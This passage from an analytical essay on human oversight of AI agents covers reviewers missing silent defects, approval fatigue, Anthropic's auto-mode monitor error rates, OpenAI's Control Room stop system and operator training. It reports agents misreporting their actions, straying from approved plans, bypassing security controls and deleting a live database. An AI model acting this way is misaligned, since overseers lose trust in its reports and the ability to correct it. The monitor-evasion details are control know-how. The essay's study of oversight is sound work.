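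In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's version ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one booking. The average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it is not an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss at work.

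People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had missed something. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed.

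The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, heart rate and breathing with a watch, and every keystroke. Heart rate and breathing didn't predict whether someone would find the defect, and eye movements didn't predict it reliably. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent more of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how busy they looked might therefore choose less effective ones.

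### Where the checking stopped

The researchers used the logs and what participants typed to work out how far each attempt got. The table shows where the 43 failed attempts ended.

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the agent had broken | 5 |
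| Produced evidence of the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never had evidence of the defect. General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to check its own code. To do better, a participant had to think of a requirement that the existing checks might not cover. One person noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and saw the program fail.

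The five people who produced the evidence but did not recognise it had, in Endsley's terms, perceived the result without understanding what it meant, so more tests alone would not have helped them. In the billing task, someone with this problem would see a positive total after a full refund and accept it.

People who rated their programming skill higher fixed more of the silent defects: 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers, and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports the claim that overseers need practised knowledge of the work itself.

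Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them which of their programs were wrong. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. One participant concluded from the feedback that the questions might contain a trap. Reviewers at work rarely get a list of what they missed, so they have less chance to improve this way.

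An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after an obvious one, but one of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. This evidence is weak, because the second figure comes from six people and the first is not far above the 39% fixed among silent defects that came before any obvious failure.

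### What reviewers check instead

The experiment gave people one short program at a time, but at work an agent may change many files, and reviewers look for quicker ways to judge the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they judged agents' work. The developers often made a plan with the agent and reviewed its output afterwards, but rarely watched it work.

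Several people trusted the agent's plan and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One read the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Some skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some trusted the agent because they didn't know a programming language or library well enough to judge its work. One gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

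Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how it worked. Other developers let agents work freely on prototypes, where a hidden fault would do little harm.

These interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. Samir Passi also co-authored this study, so it is not independent of his two papers discussed earlier.

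Reading the plan is a good shortcut only if the agent follows it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for complaints about how agents had carried out their tasks. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted the failures into 23 kinds. In 11.5% of the failures, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it misreported its actions, for example by saying it had updated a file when it had not.

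Those percentages do not measure how often agents do these things. People tend to post about failures that annoyed them, and in a test against human labels the AI model missed about a third of the failures. The researchers also left out cases where an agent simply couldn't solve a problem. But the posts show that an agent's plan and its summary can both be wrong, and a reviewer who reads only those may not notice the errors.

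Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read scenarios describing five kinds of failure and rated how serious they were and how easy to notice. They generally expected the more serious kinds, such as bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice. The correlation between the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. However, these are opinions about written scenarios, and people may have judged a failure more serious because it could go unnoticed.

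People who had experienced a particular failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people who never noticed a failure would also say they had not experienced it, so the group that reported experiencing it is partly selected for finding it noticeable.

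The survey also suggests that asking staff what their agents get wrong will produce an incomplete list. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant. Together, they mentioned 14 of the 23 types of failure. After reading the scenarios, at least one user recognised each type from experience.

In the fruit-fly laboratory, Passi and Singh saw the lead researcher, Ryo, do a quick check by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something went wrong before the agent labelled any steps. A person needs to know how flies walk to spot this, but can do so at a glance without reading any code.

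Even this check would miss labels shifted by one frame, because the lines would still alternate. It also would not have exposed the agent that used one fly's data for the whole group. The team found that error because it was testing whether agents used acceptable methods. A scientist who only wanted the average would have had less reason to look. The fieldwork shows how a knowledgeable reviewer can miss errors, but not how often this happens.

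### Approval fatigue

People with approval fatigue would approve nearly all of an agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a careful person will also approve nearly every command if almost all of them are harmless. To tell careful approval from habitual approval, someone has to include a request that the user should refuse.

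Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

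Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that check, and it benefits when customers let its agents run longer. The testers' own data was also not at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. But even if people were four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command on their own systems, they would still approve nearly half. The decline during a session is less certain evidence of fatigue, because people who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

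Plant operators who faced constant nuisance alarms also learned to accept them without reading them. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposed. Plans may be easier to form an opinion about because they come less often and describe the work as a whole. Users probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, not because they had caught an error. Still, the figures fit the interviews, in which developers thought carefully about the plan and then assumed that the agent would follow it.

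### Whether experienced users lose anything

One reply is that experienced users lose nothing by approving less, because they learn when to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures on this. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

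Anthropic's internal results seem to support this. According to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interventions by staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If people refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands, they may lose little protection by turning off approval requests.

That last point is a good argument against relying on permission requests, but the other figures are weak evidence about whether users still catch errors. A user who is asked to approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may have replaced refusals. The success rate may have risen because the agent improved. The interruption count also leaves out the errors that users let through.

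Experienced users may well be good at noticing that an agent is stuck. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed looked for signs such as an unusually long run. A silent defect produces no such sign, and experience with agents did not help people find one in the programming experiment. Mitchell and colleagues worry about users losing their understanding of the code. The number of interruptions cannot rule this out, because a user could keep interrupting at all the right moments while understanding less and less of the code.

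### When most warnings are false

An overseer can save time by reviewing only the agent actions that a monitor flags. How useful the flags are depends on how often the agent is wrong, as well as on how good the monitor is.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong actions and 2% of the correct ones. The overseer then receives about 209 flags, 9 on wrong actions and about 200 on correct ones, so only about 4% of the flags are correct.

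If she spends five minutes on each flag, she will need more than 17 hours to find nine of the ten errors, and she won't see the tenth because it isn't flagged. If she gets into the habit of dismissing flags and responds to real ones as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, she will stop about one of the nine.

As the agent improves, each flag becomes less likely to be real. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were wrong, the same monitor would produce about 288 flags, and 31% would be real. If only one action were wrong, it would still produce about 200 flags, probably with only one real. An overseer of a very reliable agent therefore has good reason to doubt each flag, which makes it harder for her to take the real one seriously.

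Anthropic measured the error rates of its two-stage automated check. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. The table applies those rates to the same 10,000 actions with 10 errors.

| Monitor | Errors caught | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
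| Both of Anthropic's stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false flags but misses one more error. Even then, about five out of six flags are false. The true share could be higher or lower, because the error rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption and Anthropic estimated how many errors the check misses from only 52 real cases. These cases were actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, such as deleting something without permission. A monitor built to catch such actions might not detect that a program ignores refunds.

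Anthropic's system handles most flags without involving the user. It blocks the action and prompts the agent to find a safer way, and it alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. After a false flag, the agent usually just tries again without interrupting the user. But the user also sees fewer of the agent's mistakes, and so has fewer chances to learn to recognize them.

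### Explaining an error after finding it

In the programming experiment, people who recognised a silent defect fixed it in 26 of 30 cases, so noticing the defect was the harder part. But each task involved a single short function, with requirements that fitted on one page. The fault could be in only a few places, and there was no long trace to search or earlier agent whose mistake might have caused it.

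Reports from real projects suggest that explaining a fault gets harder when the code is larger and someone else wrote it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even a small change, such as a font size, had taken quite some time because the developer first had to understand the agent's code. Another said that correcting an agent mid-run did not get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. One respondent to a survey by Mittal and colleagues discarded all of an agent's changes and made the intended fix by hand.

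Starting again after an agent fails is often sensible, since its work can take little effort to redo. But it also lets overseers recover without finding out what went wrong. If a misleading file or an ambiguous instruction caused the failure, the next run may fail in the same way.

The existing studies are also short compared with the time people now spend with agents. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is about 500 hours over six months. In the experiment, participants averaged between six and ten minutes on a task with a silent defect, depending on the task. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command each. Neither study retested the same people months later to see whether they had become worse at finding or explaining faults.

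A company could test this by planting faults in copies of its systems before engineers begin supervising agents, then planting faults of similar difficulty six months later. It would need a comparison group that kept doing some of the work by hand, and it would need to score detection and diagnosis separately, as the study of Boeing 747 pilots did.

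## Doing without human diagnosis

The first claim in the argument from Bainbridge is that people must diagnose some failures. It would matter much less that overseers miss defects or forget how a system works if someone could make the system safe without knowing what had gone wrong, or if another AI could find the cause. Companies already rely on both approaches.

### Stopping first

Bainbridge wanted automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to very fast failures, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

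OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes an automatic stop for the models the company is developing. A central system tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. Monitoring models read what the model under test is thinking and doing, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the next time the job requests output from a model, the software blocks the request. The stop is delayed because the software briefly reuses earlier permissions before checking again.

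If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is restored. This is the obvious kind of failure that Bainbridge wanted from automatic systems. The alarm software in Ohio failed silently, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically, without waiting for a person, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

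Stopping a model this way doesn't require knowing why it misbehaved, but refusing the next request does not cancel a command the agent has already sent. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live database with a single command that took nine seconds, so a stop that takes up to 35 seconds could easily have come too late.

Some actions also remain in effect after the agent stops. The company can ask for a payment back, but the recipient may refuse. It can change a password the agent has published, but it can't make published customer records private again. It can restore deleted data only if a backup survives somewhere the agent could not reach.

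Rolling back also requires deciding how far back to go. Suppose a shop takes 400 orders a day, and an agent started merging the wrong customer accounts 12 days ago. Yesterday's backup contains 11 days of bad merges. A backup from before the fault is clean, but restoring it would lose about 4,800 orders. To choose a backup, or to repair only the damaged accounts, the engineer has to find out when the fault began and which records it affected, which is a good part of a diagnosis.

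A stopped agent may also do the same thing again when someone restarts it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. People still had to investigate the failures, though the pause prevented further damage while they did.

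### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual reconstruction that October. In the half hour before the collapse, operators dealt with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid. Their measures, which included cutting exports to France and connecting more lines, calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

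The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, near Granada. More power plants disconnected as the voltage climbed, which let it climb further. The grid had collapsed within 27 seconds of the first large loss. Automatic systems had cut off blocks of customers, the usual defence when a grid is short of power, but this could not prevent the collapse, and cutting demand also tends to raise voltage.

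FirstEnergy's operators had well over an hour in 2003 to try to work out what was happening, but nobody could have done so in 27 seconds. Bainbridge thought only an automatic response could deal with a failure this fast, and in this case the automatic response was inadequate.

Operators had restored the grid by about four the next morning, months before the panel published its account. They needed to know which parts of the grid were live and in what order to reconnect them, but not why the voltage had gone out of control. So even a system this complicated can be restored before anyone has diagnosed the failure.

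People still had to explain the blackout afterwards. The panel called it the first of its kind in Europe, and engineers can't design a defence against a failure they don't understand. But investigators did the explaining, not operators, and they had recordings and months to study them. If agents fail this fast, a company will need such investigators more than it needs someone watching the screen.

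### AI guidance in a simulated control room

When stopping a process is expensive or dangerous, someone or something has to find the fault while it runs. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, tested whether AI could help. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person dealt with three faults. The last one threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

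The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The coloured alarms made the clearest difference to ratings. For the first fault, group 2 rated the help it got in telling alarms apart at 4.38 on average, compared with 2.81 in group 1. Ratings of the support from procedures did not differ significantly between the group with AI and the group that had the procedures on screen without AI. But these ratings are opinions, and people can rate a tool highly even if it does not help them.

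*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants who had on-screen procedures, about half of whom also had AI guidance. The AI identified the root cause of a developing fault, sometimes before any alarm, and gave the steps to take, including the exact setting for a valve. Participants with AI guidance reacted and recovered faster, followed the correct procedure more accurately and reported less workload. However, the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

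The effect on situation awareness is harder to establish. The paper's summary reports an increase, but its results show lower scores with AI on both measures. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because people with and without AI answered different questions, which Amazu and colleagues list. People without AI had to say why a particular alarm had gone off. People with AI had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. Someone could answer the questions about the suggestion by reading the screen, without being able to explain the fault.

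These participants were faster with advice, but those without it were searching through written procedures, which takes longer than reading a suggestion. Bainbridge expected people who follow a computer's advice to react more slowly than people who work out the actions for themselves, and none of these participants were doing that. An experienced operator who already knows what to do might gain nothing from the advice.

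In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), several participants did not notice an AI suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following one. Many preferred the ordinary procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then gave up on the AI. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study with a similar problem. Computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

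The experiment's most serious limitation for judging whether AI can replace human diagnosis is that the guidance was good. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested settings as the best available response and measured people partly by how closely they followed them. The results show that novices do well to accept correct advice, but not whether the same people would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. People used to saving time by following suggestions have less reason to look for errors.

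### Agents in charge of a simulated plant

Bainbridge pointed out that if a person only carries out the computer's instructions, the computer might as well operate the equipment itself. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tried this in *OperAItor*, using AI agents in a simulated chemical plant that makes and purifies acetone. When the plant's measurements become unusual, one part of the system ranks the possible faults, another looks up the related equipment and permitted actions, and an agent proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump. The agent can't override the plant's automatic safety shutdown.

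Without agents, the plant shut down in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. Vyas and Mercangöz assumed that each shutdown cost $20,000, and these charges made up about 90% of the total loss. A company with similar costs has good reason to want a diagnosis before the automatic shutdown.

The researchers then ran each scenario with four small language models and several ways of checking the agent's commands. They asked the same model to judge its own proposal, tested the proposal on a copy of the simulated plant, or applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

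| Model | No check | Same model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every version did better than no agent, and most prevented more than half of the stops. This comparison favors the agents, because a real plant has operators. In four scenarios a single pump failed, and the remedy was usually to start the spare, which a competent operator would also do. The experiment had no human group, so it can't show whether agents would do better than people.

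It is also mostly a test of choosing actions. In every row but the first, an ordinary program ranked the faults by matching symptoms, and the language model only decided what to do about them. Vyas and Mercangöz measured diagnosis separately, at the moment the monitor first confirmed a problem. The ordinary program put a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked at least one true fault in their top three in every scenario.

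Those are good scores, but every injected fault was in the catalogue the system had to choose from. A model that can only pick from a list will misdiagnose any fault that isn't on it. Some scenarios also had two or three faults, and naming any one of them counted as success. But the models were far smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the experiment probably understates what current models can do.

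In one scenario, an agent made a fault worse. A drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking, and the agent lowered the target for the drum's level. The controller responded by drawing out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent. When the researchers let the system test proposals on a copy of the plant, it reduced production and the demand on the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

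In another scenario, a vent that releases hydrogen gradually lost capacity. Two versions of the agent kept the plant running while the fault lasted, but they repeatedly changed production and pressure. The plant stopped 50 to 60 minutes after the vent had returned to normal, because a drum elsewhere had run low. An engineer called in at that point would have looked for a fault that had already ended.

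The agents had another advantage because the simulation paused while they made decisions. When the reflux pump, which returns liquid to the column, failed and nobody intervened, the plant stopped in about seven minutes. With Mistral 7B and the simulated copy, an agent took an average of 6 minutes 45 seconds to decide, on top of the time the monitor needed to confirm the fault, so it would probably have been too late on a real plant. GPT-5 nano without a check needed only eight seconds. Faster hardware would help, but the check that caught the mistake with the leaking drum was also one of the slowest.

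### Agents as first responders

Software companies have gone further with real systems. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on Amazon's Kiro team, describes an agent that investigates alarms for the service connecting Kiro's coding tools to AI models. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query behind it.

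The agent had 107 written playbooks, one for each kind of situation, and an archive of past investigations. It could look up nearly anything but change very little, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. In an earlier incident, it matched each error with the route the request had taken and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the service's isolated groups of servers. An engineer could have done the same matching, but probably not at night across dozens of accounts.

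This is a company's own account of a system built on a product it sells, and two successful investigations don't show how often the agent is wrong. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections by engineers against thousands of completed runs, but these figures don't give an error rate, because one correction may apply to many runs and engineers can correct only the mistakes they notice. The 13-minute diagnosis also didn't determine whether the cause was a software bug or a problem with adding capacity, and the engineer on call decided what to do about it.

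Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that every company should work this way, and go further. Agents should respond to every alert, investigate it, write the repair and page a person only when they are stuck. He points out that companies set their alert thresholds to spare engineers' attention, which is unnecessary when agents respond. An agent could run thousands of checks and catch slowdowns too small to wake an engineer for. People would judge a completed investigation instead of gathering the evidence themselves. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

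He also proposes a test in which a team gives an agent its noisiest alert for two weeks, has it post its findings before any engineer looks, and counts how often the engineers conclude something the agent did not. The order spoils the comparison, because an engineer who has just read a plausible answer may not look for another. It would be better for engineers to investigate a sample of the alerts without seeing the agent's findings. The noisiest alert is also a poor choice because most of its alarms are probably false, so an agent could do well by dismissing them all.

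Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, answered Tane the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He expects agents to resolve many incidents but worries about the one they try and fail to resolve. Their failed repairs would make it worse before anybody called an engineer, who would then have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents themselves. The agents might also keep making changes while engineers were trying to undo them.

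Such an incident is still Hochstein's prediction, but the leaking drum and the hydrogen vent show that the mechanism is possible, at least with small models in a simulation. His argument also applies mainly to agents that act. An agent that only reads logs can mislead an engineer, but it can't put the system in a state nobody intended. Tane suggests first giving the agent read-only access, and a speaker at a conference of the computing association USENIX proposed the same default, with a preview and a person's confirmation before any change. The two sides therefore agree most about diagnosis and disagree most about the step from analysis to action, where the meta-analysis of automation experiments also found the sharpest trade-off.

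Even a read-only agent takes over the routine incidents engineers used to practise on, so Tane's engineers would have less experience when a new kind of problem arose.

### When both models make the same mistake

Using one AI to diagnose another works best if they make different mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a model judging its own proposals may repeat its errors. In their experiment, there were two more stops with the judge than with no check when the model was Llama 3.2 3B, and also when it was GPT-5 nano deciding repeatedly. The judge made little or no difference in the other three cases. They ran each scenario only once, so a difference of two could be chance, but there is no sign that self-review helped much.

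A larger model did not solve the problem either. In a follow-up on six scenarios that had gone badly, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini both sometimes proposed pumping more liquid out of a drum that was already draining, even though they had the relevant information. If an engineer had asked one model to check the other, both could have agreed on the wrong action.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and a diagnosing model usually misses 10% of errors. If the two models fail independently, 10 errors go undetected. Now suppose half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding both models share, and the diagnosing model misses all 50 of those and 10% of the rest. Then 55 go undetected. A company that had tested the diagnosing model on errors unrelated to the misunderstanding would still believe it caught 90%.

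The Kiro team puts difficult questions to models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. That should reduce mistakes specific to one model. Agreement is less informative, because the models may have learned from much of the same material or may be working from the same false information. In the earlier warehouse example, a checker from another company would also have confirmed the wrong averages if it had received only the mistaken note.

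A check that uses a different method can help more than another opinion. In the formaldehyde experiment, one part of the AI had learned its valve settings by trial and error, while another used a diagram of causes and effects that experts had built from the plant's physics. The system displayed an exact setting only if it fell within the range the diagram allowed. A mass balance is similarly independent because it relies on flow meters and arithmetic, not on anyone's theory of the fault.

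### Rejecting a wrong diagnosis

Reviewing an AI's diagnosis is easier than making one from scratch, because the reviewer can work out what else would be true if the diagnosis were right, and check whether it is. Suppose an online shop's checkout becomes slow just after a software update, and an agent blames the update. If the agent is right, servers still running the old version should be fast. If the reviewer finds that they are slow too, the update is probably not the cause, and the problem is more likely to be in something all the servers share, such as the database.

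To do this she has to know that some servers still run the old version and that they all use one database. Otherwise, she sees a chart on which the slowdown follows the update, and the explanation looks convincing. Bainbridge worried that an operator who disagreed with a computer would be unable to trace how it had reached its decision. Links to the agent's queries largely solve that problem, but they cover only the queries the agent ran, and the evidence against a wrong diagnosis would often come from one it did not run.

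The OperAItor system prompts its diagnosing model to list evidence against each possible fault and checks that would distinguish between the faults. An engineer with this list needs less knowledge, because she can run checks she would not have thought of. The list will still omit any cause the model did not propose.

Sometimes she does not need to judge the diagnosis. Undoing the update takes a few minutes and does little harm, so she can let the agent try it and see whether the checkout speeds up. If it does not, the diagnosis was probably wrong. If it does, that is only moderate evidence that the diagnosis was right, since the rush of customers may have ended at the same moment. But the shop is working again, and someone can look into the cause the next day.

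That approach covers many everyday failures, which weakens the claim that people must diagnose. But it requires that someone can reverse the repair and that people can see whether it worked. An agent's proposal to delete apparently duplicate customer records may meet neither condition, because the deletion may be permanent and the remaining records will look tidy whether or not the diagnosis was right. A person who approves that repair has to know beforehand how records for two different customers could look like duplicates.

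## Ways to keep people able to diagnose

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If a company found that idea laughable, she wrote, it had to provide a simulator. An engineer who supervises AI agents could similarly investigate a few faults herself each week, or practise on a copy of the system. Other measures change what she sees on her screen, how her employer organises the work, or what the law requires. Much of the evidence for them comes from students running simulated plants.

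### Refresher practice

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured how much a half-hour refresher helps. They ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students, who spent two hours learning a procedure of at least 13 steps for starting up a simulated waste water plant. A week later, a quarter of the students practised it four times with the manual, a quarter performed it once as a test, and a quarter did exercises about it on a computer, such as putting the steps in order. The rest had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started the plant without help.

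The table shows the average number of mistakes in that final start-up, as a percentage of the mistakes a student could have made.

| Procedure | Practice | Test | Exercises | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Practice had the best result each time. But the students who practised went through the procedure four times, while those who took the test went through it only once, so the repetition may have mattered more than the method. In the second experiment, the refreshers as a group did not significantly reduce mistakes, although practice did better than the test.

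These students were following a procedure they had already learned, so the results are better evidence about recovery than about diagnosis. The same is largely true of *What should I do now?*, a field study in the chemical industry. In that study, 24 trainee technicians who refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality made fewer errors and responded faster.

Half an hour is a short time to spend refreshing one procedure, but an engineer responsible for 20 would need ten hours each time she refreshed them all. She would also have practised only procedures that somebody had already written down.

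### Learning to find unfamiliar faults

Engineers cannot simulate a fault they have not thought of, and Bainbridge pointed out that even when they can foresee a fault, they may not know how the plant would respond to it. She concluded that training should teach general strategies. A trainer can set faults that are new to the trainee, so that the trainee practises working out the cause from the information available.

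In the 1970s, two British researchers, Duncan and Shepherd, built a simulator to train people to diagnose plant failures, described in *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975). *Training Process Control Skills* (Shepherd, 1992) describes a later version of the method. Trainees first learn how the parts of the plant connect and how its automatic controllers behave. They then learn five to ten rules of thumb, one at a time, and after each new rule they practise on faults they can diagnose with the rules learned so far.

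One rule is to look for where the disturbance began, which is usually the affected part furthest upstream. Another is to check whether the automatic control there is working. If the control is working, and a vessel's level is high but little flows through its outlet, something is blocking the outlet.

That rule applies to the debutaniser at Milford Haven, which kept filling while the control system showed its outlet valve as open. An operator who had practised the rule would have had reason to doubt the screen, but would still have needed to collect the readings from separate displays.

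During practice, the instructor hides every reading until the trainee asks for it. The order in which the trainee asks for readings shows whether she is applying the rules or guessing from a familiar pattern. According to Shepherd, the rules, unlike pattern recognition, help with faults a trainee has never met. Duncan and Shepherd had noted a drawback in 1975. The technique makes people take readings one at a time, which may not be how they would normally solve the problem.

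A software company could do the same with records of past incidents. The engineer would start with the customer's complaint and ask for one log or chart at a time, without needing a working copy of the system. Bainbridge thought still pictures were enough for faults that trainees could identify from settled readings, but that trainees needed a moving simulation for faults that only show up as changes over time. An agent's trace already records the order of events, so engineers could learn to diagnose many of its failures from records, without a simulation.

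Rasmussen's topographic search, which compares a system with its normal state, is a good candidate for general training. Goodstein (1986), in *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants*, explains that it relies on a model of normal operation and needs no record of earlier faults, so an unknown fault, or several at once, is less likely to mislead the person searching. Goodstein's report on a Nordic research project also found that operators were very satisfied with a course in diagnostic rules because it gave them a method for disturbances that their instructions did not cover, though their satisfaction doesn't show that they diagnosed better.

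Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues measured diagnosis in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*. Forty students learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and to identify five faults. One group drilled each fault five times. A second practised shifting attention between keeping the system stable and finding the fault. A third did the same, but the trainers also sometimes froze the simulation, asked what was happening and what would happen next, and discussed the answers.

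The table shows how often each group made a wrong diagnosis six weeks later.

| Training | Practised faults | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | 33% | 46% |
| Shifting attention | 41% | 38% |
| Shifting attention, with questions | 52% | 36% |

Drilling helped most with the faults people had drilled and least with new ones, but the differences on new faults are small. The drill group got 18 of 39 new faults wrong, and the question group got 15 of 42 wrong. The question group had done worse than the drill group on new faults in a test straight after training. It also scored no higher on situation awareness in the later tests, although the questions were meant to improve it.

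The "new" faults were new only in that nobody had practised them, since everyone had a manual describing 16 faults. The experiment is reasonable evidence that drilling particular faults prepares people poorly for others. It is weaker evidence for any one alternative to drilling, and experiments disagree about how much rules of thumb help with an entirely different kind of fault. The Boeing 747 pilots' training on puzzling instrument readings made no visible difference, which also suggests that narrow drills have limits.

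### Planting faults

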